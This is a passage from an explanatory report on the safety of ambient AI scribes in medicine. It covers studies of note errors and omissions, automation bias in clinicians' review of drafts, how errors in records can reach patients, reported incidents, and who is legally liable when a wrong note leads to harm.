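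- Morey and colleagues compared an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency department encounters. Note quality was similar for adults and lower with AI for children, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Physicians added more text of their own when they used AI, which suggests that the comparison covered finished notes. But it measured quality rather than errors, and most clinicians don't have a human scribe.
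- *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared about 5,000 annual visit notes written with an AI scribe with similar numbers written with a human scribe or with none. These were notes from real care, but the researchers looked at how clinicians documented and treated psychiatric symptoms, not at whether the notes were correct.
- For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, 47 first-year medical students revised notes they had already written, using an AI draft of the same simulated visit. Blinded raters saw few notable changes. The students began with their own note, whereas a clinician using a scribe begins with the software's version and may never recall what it left out.

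The randomised UCLA trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* had suitable groups for directly comparing notes written with and without an AI scribe, but the researchers did not audit the signed notes. An audit would also need a recording of each visit in both groups, and doctors who work without a scribe normally have no reason to record their visits.

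## Why clinicians miss mistakes when they review the draft

A clinician reviewing a draft note can usually check it only against their memory of the visit. To correct a mistake, they have to remember what happened, notice that the draft differs, and trust their memory over the text. Some products keep the recording, but few clinicians would have time to replay it. In the UCLA trial, the faster of the two scribes saved 41 seconds per note, far less time than replaying a visit would take.

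Using a scribe may weaken a clinician's memory of the visit. People remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it, a finding known as the generation effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that clinicians who rely on scribes may therefore recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes. Raka and colleagues add that writing a note makes a clinician pull together the information from the visit and decide what matters, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly. Both arguments rest on general research into memory and attention, not on tests of clinicians using scribes.

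Delay makes mistakes harder to catch. The Davis physicians often checked their drafts hours after the visit, by which time they could have seen a dozen other patients. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) advises clinicians to review the draft at the end of the visit if they can, but the next patient may already be waiting.

### Missing facts and plausible inventions

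An omission gives the reviewer nothing to react to. If a patient takes three medicines and the draft lists two, the list still looks complete, and the clinician can find the gap only by recalling the third medicine without a prompt. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that looking for missing information brings back part of the work that scribes are supposed to remove.

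*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measures this weakness in AI checkers. Eight versions of a checker scored pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5, they reached 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the faulty note from the correct one for added or altered statements, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts. The researchers think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check.

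It is less certain that omissions are harder to notice than other errors. The same paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But those physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message. A clinician reviewing a scribe's draft has to remember the missing fact, and no experiment has tested reviewers in that situation.

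Plausible inventions are hard to notice because they make a note look more careful, whereas careless notes tend to be short, vague or garbled. Examination findings suggest that the doctor examined the patient, a recorded allergy suggests that the doctor asked about allergies, and an exact date suggests that someone worked out when the pain began. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, scribes invented all three.

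Routine tasks are especially easy to misremember. A doctor who listens to 15 chests a day may not recall whether this patient's was one of them, and could conclude that it was because the draft reports clear lungs. An article in Medical Xpress (2024) warns that tired or inexperienced clinicians might trust the AI over their own memory.

### Automation bias

Clinicians can miss mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using software that advises them. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care states that clinicians are "susceptible to automation bias" when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, similarly warns in *Using AI medical scribes* (2025) that as clinicians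 get used to AI-drafted notes, they may be tempted to spend less time on review, sign without reading carefully and assume that the software captured everything important.

A scribe's good record of accuracy can make clinicians more likely to miss its mistakes. AHRQ notes that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and that their vigilance can fade when errors are rare. Bala (2026), an analyst at a medical billing company, writes in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, "A scribe that was wrong half the time would keep you sharp." This is opinion, but it fits the older research on automation.

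Time pressure and heavy workloads also increase automation bias, according to AHRQ, and these are the conditions that lead clinicians to want a scribe. In simulation studies, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to O'Kane and colleagues, which comes to 90 minutes a day for 20 visits. Checking each of those notes for one more minute would add 20 minutes, more than the 16 minutes of documentation time that adopters saved in the five-centre study.

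The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the images and could have relied on their own reading.

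The experiment doesn't show how often a doctor will accept a wrong sentence in a note. Rating a mammogram is a difficult judgment, whereas a doctor who has just prescribed a drug may remember it clearly. The experiment also tested suggested ratings, not prose. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent and confident text could plausibly strengthen automation bias, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

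### What clinicians change in the drafts

Hospitals can measure how much clinicians change a draft by comparing it with the signed note. At Davis, Taylor and colleagues obtained figures from the vendor for 960 of the 7,545 notes. The vendor counted every word that a physician added, deleted or replaced and divided the total by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and physicians did not edit 143 of the notes (14.9%) at all. Physicians' individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

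Bala treats the Davis figures as evidence that physicians stop checking, but they could equally show that many drafts needed little work. In the quality survey at Davis, physicians reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts, so all 143 unedited notes could have been among the good ones. But if the unedited drafts contained errors as often as the surveyed ones did, about 46 of them went into the record with an error, including about eight with a serious one. Taylor and colleagues don't report how often the unedited drafts contained errors.

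The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance. Changing a dose from 50 mg to 500 mg in a 400-word note alters 0.25% of the words. A physician could rewrite a third of the same note for style and leave the wrong dose in place.

The amount clinicians edit a draft can be a poor guide to whether they found serious errors in it. Ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis reported no errors above negligible risk in the 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. The samples are small, but the specialists evidently changed a lot of text that they didn't consider a safety problem.

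Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time for early signs that physicians' vigilance has changed. A sudden fall in one physician's editing would be worth investigating, though it could also mean that the vendor had improved the software or that the physician had learned to speak in a way that produces better drafts.

### Editing at Irvine

Several larger studies come from the University of California, Irvine, and probably draw on many of the same notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 draft note sections with the final versions. The counts of everyday terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical terms, such as "hypertension", both fell by more than a quarter, so clinicians were mostly shortening the text. Cutting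 could remove invented details or repetition, but it could also remove a fact that the next doctor needs.

Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they edited:

| Group | Clinicians | Average change in everyday terms | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 (84.5%) | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 (13.5%) | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 (1.9%) | Near zero | 100% |

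Clinicians who never change a draft therefore seem to be rare, at least at Irvine. Even the four minimal editors may have made corrections that a count of terms could miss, such as a changed dose. But the figures would look the same whether the 175 moderate editors read every line or just trimmed the longest paragraphs.

Clinicians' changes to hedging, words such as "likely" and "possible" that express uncertainty, are better evidence that they pay attention to meaning. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 draft sections with the final versions, focusing on passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added hedging to reworded text that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all the hedging from the text they reworded. The most common substitution changed "likely" to "possibly".

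Some of the increase in hedging may have come from length, because the reworded passages with hedging grew from about 13 words to 20, and longer text has more room for hedges. Still, the increase fits the complaint from Irvine clinicians that scribes record possible diagnoses as confirmed. It doesn't show how many overconfident statements stayed in the notes, because about 90% of the sections had no hedging-related rewording, and Zhou and colleagues did not check whether any of those needed it.

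Clinicians also edit drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. Of the 30 clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed, 26 mentioned making notes more professional or easier to review. Specialty-specific detail and billing, legal and evidentiary requirements were each mentioned by 25. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. One said that doctors write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" to protect themselves legally in case the patient turns out to have it.

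In their separate analysis of 200 edited notes, Guo and colleagues found that most edits concerned clinical content. Symptoms appeared in 30.3% of the edits and medicines in 27.3%, whereas changes to tone or certainty appeared in about 7%. But the researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. An edit to a medicine could have fixed an error, added a useful detail or introduced a new mistake. To calculate what share of errors clinicians catch, researchers would also need to count the errors that clinicians left uncorrected.

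### Less editing and more errors at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at NYU Langone Health in New York that looked at both editing and the errors that remained. The experiment used two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one written by the patient's own doctors and one drafted by AI from the notes in the patient's record. It did not involve a scribe or a recorded conversation.

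Ten resident doctors edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and then three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the characters in the AI summaries and 44.8% of those in the doctors' summaries.

Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing which was which. They rated the AI summaries as more complete but found more errors in them. They judged that the doctors' summary had fewer invented or incorrect statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and that the AI summary had fewer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, the doctors' summary was only slightly better, so most of the errors were probably minor.

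William Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead time-pressed doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians" that its output is correct (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*).

The experiment doesn't show that trust in AI caused the errors, because the residents didn't know which summaries came from AI. The AI drafts may have started with more errors, or their polished style may have made errors harder to see. Small and colleagues did not count errors before editing, so the share that the residents caught is unknown. The software was an early system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and often summarized other summaries, which muddled the order of events. Newer models can read much more of a record at once and don't need that extra step.

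The result shows that a lightly edited text can contain more errors than a heavily edited one. A hospital that took the drop in editing as proof of quality would have missed the extra errors.

### The missing catch rate

The most important measure of clinicians' review is the catch rate, the share of errors in drafts that clinicians correct before signing. Raka and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no study that had measured it for AI scribes, and none appears to have come out by early December. They point out that relying on review assumes that clinicians can find the errors and that they actually review the drafts.

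The closest evidence comes from an experiment on replies to patients' messages, published by Biro and colleagues in April 2025. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

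That implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. The rate for scribe notes could be higher, because the clinician took part in the conversation and real patients depend on the notes, unlike the simulated replies. It could also be lower, because a note is usually longer than a reply and the clinician has no written message to compare it with.

O'Kane and colleagues cite research on older dictation software that found a much more favourable figure, a reduction of almost 90% in clinically significant errors, though checking dictation is a narrower task.

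These two figures are far enough apart to make a large difference in practice. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a clinician sees 20 patients a day and uses a scribe for all of them, and that 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis physicians' own checks. The clinician would receive about one such draft a day (20 × 0.053 = 1.06). The number that gets into the record depends on the catch rate:

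serious errors signed per day = visits × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Drafts signed with a serious error | Over 200 clinic days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About one every nine working days | 21 |
| 50% | About one every two working days | 106 |
| 30% | About three every four working days | 148 |

A clinician who catches 50% of the serious errors leaves five times as many in the signed notes as one who catches 90%. An error counts as serious if it could cause serious harm when left uncorrected, whether or not a patient was injured. The 5.3% may be too high for newer scribes, or too low because the Davis physicians missed some errors.

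A more accurate scribe could still leave more errors in the record if clinicians reviewed its drafts less carefully. If an update halved the error rate to 2.65% but clinicians' catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, serious errors in signed notes would rise from 21 to 53 over 200 days. At a 50% catch rate, the scribe's error rate would have to fall to about 1.1% to keep the number at 21.

Clinicians would also struggle to estimate their own catch rate. In this example, a clinician who catches 90% of serious errors finds one almost every day, while one who catches 50% finds one every other day. Neither sees the errors they miss, so the less careful reviewer could easily conclude that the scribe is more accurate than the careful reviewer thinks it is.

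## How a mistake in the record can harm a patient

A mistake in a signed note physically harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to do something they would otherwise have done. In their February editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) accept that scribes save time but call their safety an urgent and unanswered question. They want studies to compare patient outcomes when clinicians use a scribe with outcomes when clinicians take notes in other ways. They also point out that scribes could prevent some harm by reducing the burnout and overload that lead clinicians to make errors.

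As a warning sign, the editorial cites an expert review of assessments that an AI tool called Y-KNOT had drafted for patients about to have an anaesthetic. The experts rated most of the drafts positively but judged that about one in six would negatively affect clinical decisions. The review did not measure patient outcomes.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, replied in August that researchers should keep measuring errors after the clinician signs the note. They propose following each error from the visit into the draft, the signed note, and then later notes, referrals, handoffs, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. Researchers would check whether the information was still correct when somebody reused it, whether anyone corrected the error, and whether it affected care. The error counts from Davis and from the audit by Fox and colleagues cover only the draft.

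### How an error spreads after signing

Some errors spread when another clinician reads the note. Sorin and Klang point out that if a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. The same omission can reach a specialist who has never met the patient through a referral letter, or the doctor covering the night shift through a handoff.

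Clinicians also copy text from one note to the next. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes an anonymous Reddit post by a physician assistant who was on medical leave with a serious illness. The physician assistant found that notes from ambient software gave wrong dates for the start of symptoms and recorded new problems as chronic. Other clinicians had already copied the mistakes into later notes. Anyone comparing those notes would have found that they agreed, but only because the text had been copied. The post describes trouble with disability benefits but no physical injury.

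Most electronic records keep medication lists and orders separate from the text of the note, so a wrong sentence in a note does not normally start or stop a prescription. But if somebody uses the note to update the list or write an order, a wrong dose in the note becomes the official one.

Billing codes can spread an error outside the clinic. A coder who finds a diagnosis in the note assigns a code to it, and the code may go to an insurer, a disease registry or a quality report. If the doctor later corrects the note, the code must be corrected separately everywhere it was sent.

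AI tools that summarize charts can also harm patients by treating an error in an earlier note as confirmed. John Lee called this "laundered history" in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. Because a summary is shorter than the original notes, it may also leave out the detail that would have exposed the mistake. Many physicians in the American Medical Association's survey already used such tools.

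*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that scribes' errors may be more uniform and harder to see than clinicians' errors, and so more likely to spread unnoticed. A scribe that mishandles a common phrase could make the same mistake in many charts, whereas a doctor who misremembers a visit affects only one, though nobody appears to have measured this.

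A scribe can also leave the reasoning out of a treatment plan. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), showed the workshop two treatment plans for lupus. In the plan written without a scribe, Yazdany put reducing steroids first and explained what to do if a higher dose of another drug upset the patient's stomach again. The scribe's plan was mostly a list of drugs and doses, so a colleague relying on it would have to guess what to do if the stomach trouble came back. Yazdany does not use the scribe's version of the plan section.

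### The decision to stop tacrolimus

Yazdany also described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The visit ended with a clear decision to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Yazdany's slides do not show whether anyone signed the draft, and they describe no injury.

The sentence reverses the decision but looks routine because many patients take tacrolimus for years. The table shows what could happen if a clinician signed such a note, based on how clinics usually work. It is not an account of this patient's care.

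| Later reader | What they might do | What could stop the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Resume the drug after reading "continue" in the visit summary | Remembering the decision and calling the clinic |
| Pharmacist | Refill the prescription if nobody cancelled it | A cancellation, or the patient mentioning the side effects |
| Family doctor | Renew the prescription, believing that the specialist wants it | Asking what the patient takes and why |
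| Hospital doctor | Restart the drug when admitting the patient | Comparing the note with the patient's account and recent refills |
| Clinician using an AI chart summary | Treat tacrolimus as a current medicine | Checking the medication list |

If the clinician cancelled the prescription during the visit, the medication list contradicts the note, and a careful reader has a reason to ask. If the clinician did not cancel it, the list and the note agree and are both wrong. In either case, a community pharmacist may see no contradiction, because pharmacists usually see the prescription and not the note.

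The patient is probably the best check on the record because they felt the side effects and heard the decision. They are much less likely to catch a mistake if they are confused, are too ill to speak, or assume from the written instructions that the clinician changed their mind.

Several checks help less if they rely on the same information. Suppose the patient, the pharmacist and the next clinician each have a 50% chance of noticing the mistake. If their chances were independent, the mistake would get past all three one time in eight. If the pharmacist and the clinician relied on the same medication list, so that they always caught or missed the mistake together, it would get past all three one time in four.

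Even if the patient stops taking tacrolimus, a doctor who later reads in the note that the patient was continuing it, and finds no mention of side effects, might prescribe it again.

### Reported incidents and near misses

No public report appears to confirm that an AI scribe's mistake physically injured a patient. Many reports describe wrong notes, including some that frightened patients or caused them practical problems.

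*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of comments from clinicians, which UCSF physicians submitted through the app of a scribe made by Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits, and 55 of them left 467 comments. The team set aside 77 that did not concern safety. Of the remaining 390, 72 (18.5%) were about medication errors, such as wrong names, doses or instructions.

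The physicians were commenting on the scribe's own notes, so the errors almost certainly came from the scribe. The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate, because one physician submitted 151 of them, 415 physicians submitted none, and a physician can fix a mistake without reporting it. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signals that safety problems exist. They did not study what happened to the patients, and the physicians had already noticed these errors.

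*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 feedback entries from September to December 2025 about Hyperscribe, a scribe used with the Canvas Medical record system. In response to one problem, the developers changed the scribe's instructions so that it would distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Confusing the two could produce a mistake like the one with tacrolimus. Another investigation concerned one patient's data contaminating another's, and the root cause was unclear. The project team classified the investigations by its response, such as fixing the software, rather than by the effect on patients.

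Patients have found errors that clinicians missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws partly on 44 accounts that people chose to share. One came from a healthcare professional who found a misdiagnosis in a summary of their own care, which a patient without medical training might have believed. The clinic eventually corrected it, but the professional called the experience "very traumatising".

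Stanciuc reports other errors that the same watchdog attributes to scribes. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped "null" from "null demyelination". One summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine, and another recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Stanciuc describes no physical injuries from these errors.

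The cause is less certain in the Australian case of the false drug-use claim. Gefen reports that a urologist's letter to Rebecca Green's family doctor said Green was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. A doctor who accepted that explanation might have stopped looking for the real cause. Green found the claim after kidney stone surgery and feared it would affect a workers' compensation case. The urologist corrected the letter and blamed an error in dictation or transcription, but could not tell exactly how the claim got in. Green described distress but no physical injury.

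The clearest example of an AI error that affected later care involved a tool that summarizes documents sent to general practices, rather than a scribe. Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported on the tool, called Annie. Its summary for a London man in his twenties, who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, wrongly listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. He then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false diagnosis. When he came in for a blood test, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found the AI summary. He had a brief scare but no reported injury.

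A National Health Service representative told Nolan that a staff member had noticed the mistakes while reviewing the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version to the record instead of the corrected one.

Other warnings concern mistakes with no known effect on a patient. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports that doctors at a webinar run by Avant, an Australian medical defence organisation, described records of a neurological examination that never took place and an oral contraceptive for a male patient. Futurism's *Tell Me, Doc* reports that Ontario's auditor general found inaccuracies in the output of scribes from all 20 approved vendors during procurement tests, and warned that such errors could harm patients.

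In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 73 of 141 scribe users (52%) thought the errors were insignificant or minor and did not affect care. This is some evidence that most errors are harmless, but the doctors could judge only the errors they had found.

### Why harm is hard to count

Hospitals often don't know whether an AI error reached a patient. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. HIT Consultant's *ECRI Expands Problem Reporting Network to Track Clinical AI Errors* reports that 31% had come across an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year. Only 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care, but 35% were unsure. The figures cover every kind of AI, though scribes were the tools these leaders encountered most often.

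Incident reports may not mention AI. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects reports from healthcare facilities in Pennsylvania, asks staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description of an event and to name the software. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Matthew Taylor, 2025) is a preliminary exploration of AI-related events in those reports. Any such search is likely to miss events whose reporters didn't know AI was involved.

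The person reporting an incident may have no way to know whether an AI scribe was used. Stanford's notes include a statement that the clinician used a scribe, but if another doctor copies one sentence from such a note, the copy won't include that statement. Patients often don't know either. In a poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware that an AI scribe had been used. Many of those visits probably didn't involve one, but some patients may not have been told.

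Even when someone suspects that an AI scribe caused an error, the original audio may no longer exist. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the patient or doctor misspoke or the software made the mistake. Proving in court that the mistake caused an injury is also difficult.

Omissions are especially hard to trace. A symptom left out of the record might contribute to a late diagnosis months later, when nobody remembers the patient mentioning it. The Patient Safety Authority similarly warns that clinicians may follow a wrong AI recommendation and discover the error only much later.

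Regulators' data don't fill the gap. Makers of medical devices generally have to report serious incidents, but Coiera and Fraile-Navarro say many scribes fall outside the definition of a device. They add that vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety evidence that no regulator demands. In England, where 27 scribes are in use, the regulator has not classified them as medical devices, according to Stanciuc.

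A count of injuries from AI scribe errors would also need to be compared with injuries from errors in ordinary notes. In a March 2025 survey of 1,800 adults in England, 23% had noticed inaccurate or missing details in their medical records, Pharmacy Business reports. That figure covers errors from any cause.

Injuries may also be too rare for one clinic to notice. A Pennsylvania study, summarized by Becker's Hospital Review, found 3,099 reports of events related to electronic health records between 2004 and 2012. Fifteen involved temporary harm and one involved significant harm. The study predates AI scribes, and many events probably went unreported, but it suggests that most reported record errors don't injure anyone.

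Rare injuries could still add up. In the earlier illustration, 5.3% of drafts contain serious errors and clinicians catch half of them. If one in 200 of the missed errors injured a patient, there would be one injury in about 7,500 visits. A clinician with 4,000 visits a year would cause one roughly every two years and might never connect it to a note. At that rate, the 50,123 UCSF visits would have led to about seven injuries, and a study of physicians' comments could have missed them all.

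## Who is liable when a wrong note leads to harm

Malpractice law in the United States is mostly state law, but the basic test is similar across the country. According to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, a patient must typically prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Appellate courts have rarely dealt with AI scribes.

The drug interaction that Healthcare Dive mentions, with some invented details, can show how these apply. A patient tells a family doctor that a hospital in another state has prescribed warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The AI scribe leaves it out of the draft note. The doctor signs the note and doesn't add warfarin to the medication list. Two weeks later, a doctor at an urgent care clinic reads the note and prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The patient bleeds internally and spends a week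 in hospital.

| Element | What the patient must prove | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The doctor owed the patient professional care | Both doctors treated the patient, and courts have held that the duty includes keeping competent records |
| Breach | The doctor's care fell below the standard of care | A reasonably careful family doctor would have noticed that the warfarin was missing |
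| Causation | The breach caused the injury | If the note had listed warfarin, the urgent care doctor would have chosen another antibiotic |
| Damage | The injury led to a loss that the law compensates | Hospital bills, lost earnings and pain |

Duty and damage would be easy to prove here, so the two sides would mostly argue about breach and causation. The law requires reasonable care, not perfect notes, and small changes to the story could defeat the claim against the family doctor:

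- The urgent care doctor never opened the note, so the omission had no effect on the prescription.
- The patient told the urgent care doctor about the warfarin, and the doctor prescribed the antibiotic anyway.
- A pharmacist caught the interaction. The note was just as wrong, but nobody was injured.
- The family doctor asked about medicines and the patient forgot to mention warfarin. The note was incomplete, but the doctor may have done everything a careful doctor would.

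According to the Washington journal, the full chain of events is unlikely in any individual case, but the risk is higher where patients often change clinicians, because each new clinician relies heavily on earlier notes. Even a strong case may never reach a lawyer. Mello notes in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that few negligent injuries become claims.

### The clinician who signed

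The family doctor is the most obvious person to sue over the omission. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a Medical Economics podcast that physicians bear the main legal risk because they sign the record and make the clinical decision. MedPro Group, another insurer, likewise says in *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Healthcare* that a scribe doesn't absolve clinicians of responsibility for their notes. Chief medical information officers at several health systems mostly agree that the clinician is the final checkpoint, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026).

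A doctor's signature on a wrong note establishes whose note it is but does not prove negligence. The patient still has to show that the doctor's review fell short of reasonable care.

How a court would judge the doctor's review of the note depends partly on which standard of care it applies. Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what others in the same specialty customarily do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of US law influence courts, approved a standard based on what medical professionals regard as competent. Mello quotes the standard's comment that "it should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." State courts can choose whether to follow the new standard.

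The choice could matter because clinicians may check drafts quickly. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, describes a large Swedish study in which clinicians reported spending 4.7 minutes on each note but spent only 93 seconds editing it. In the AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room*, a physician suggests that reviewing a day's notes may take 15 minutes, which is 45 seconds a note for 20 visits.

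If most family doctors spent 45 seconds reviewing a draft, the doctor in the example could defend the review as normal under the custom standard. Under the newer standard, the patient could reply that 45 seconds isn't enough to check a list of medicines, however many doctors do it.

The doctor might also argue that it was reasonable to rely on the software, but one recent case suggests that this won't always work. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, in which a heart-screening program wrongly classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians followed the program's output, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves.

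A doctor who used a scribe may have a weaker excuse than those physicians. Mello notes that it is hard to prove a clinician was unreasonable to accept an AI's output when nobody can see how the AI reached it. But the family doctor could have checked the note without understanding the scribe, because the patient had mentioned the warfarin in the room. Still, omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, and an expert witness could testify that a careful doctor might have missed this one. No court appears to have decided how carefully a clinician must review a scribe's draft.

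The family doctor also failed to add warfarin to the medication list, a mistake that had nothing to do with AI. The patient's lawyer could build the case on that failure and never mention the scribe, so some claims that involve a scribe's error may look like ordinary malpractice cases.

### The later prescriber

The urgent care doctor had a separate duty to find out what the patient was taking before prescribing. If the doctor asked and the patient forgot to mention the warfarin, the doctor's reliance on a recent signed note looks reasonable. If the doctor didn't ask, the patient could sue both doctors.

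The family doctor might then blame the urgent care doctor for the whole injury. US courts often reject that argument when the later mistake was foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that another doctor will rely on a note. In many states, a jury could find both doctors negligent and divide the damages between them.

### The hospital or practice

An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, a rule known as vicarious liability. If the family doctor was an employee, the patient could therefore sue the practice as well, but would still have to prove that the doctor was negligent. Suing the practice on this basis is harder if the doctor was an independent contractor.

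The patient could also accuse the organisation of its own negligence in how it chose, introduced or monitored the scribe. Srivastava says hospitals and health systems face liability if they fail to vet AI tools, train staff or put safeguards in place. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, said on the same podcast that a health system should check a tool for the ways it will use it and not assume that test results from one setting apply to another.

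There is some precedent for suing a hospital over software. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha also describe, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. A patient might try the same approach over a scribe's error, since vendors usually present scribes as administrative tools. This could avoid some of the special procedures many states require for malpractice claims.

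A court deciding what a careful hospital would do might look at joint guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) explain in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it calls for a committee to oversee AI, tests on the hospital's own patients before deployment, and continuous monitoring afterwards. When they wrote, hospitals did not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation. But courts can treat guidance from reputable organisations as evidence of reasonable care, and a physician could use this guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the scribe.

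Many hospitals would struggle to meet that standard. Palmieri and colleagues cite research finding that 61% of hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had tested it for bias on their own data. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals may have to trust the vendor's assurances. Courts may take a hospital's limited resources into account.

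The patient would also have to show that better oversight would have prevented this omission. That would be easier if the hospital had ignored repeated reports from clinicians that the scribe left out medicines. If the scribe usually recorded medicines correctly and missed this one by chance, even careful monitoring might not have prevented the error.

A doctor's failure to tell the patient about the scribe would probably add little to a malpractice claim. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, argue that the doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't require doctors to disclose the scribe, because the doctrine covers the risks of treatments and current scribes don't make treatment decisions. Laws on recording conversations may still require consent, and breaking them can lead to separate claims even if the note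 has no errors.

### The vendor

A patient could sue the scribe's vendor for negligence or under product liability law, which covers injuries from defective products. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and examined 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside healthcare. Their analysis and later legal commentary point to several obstacles to such suits.

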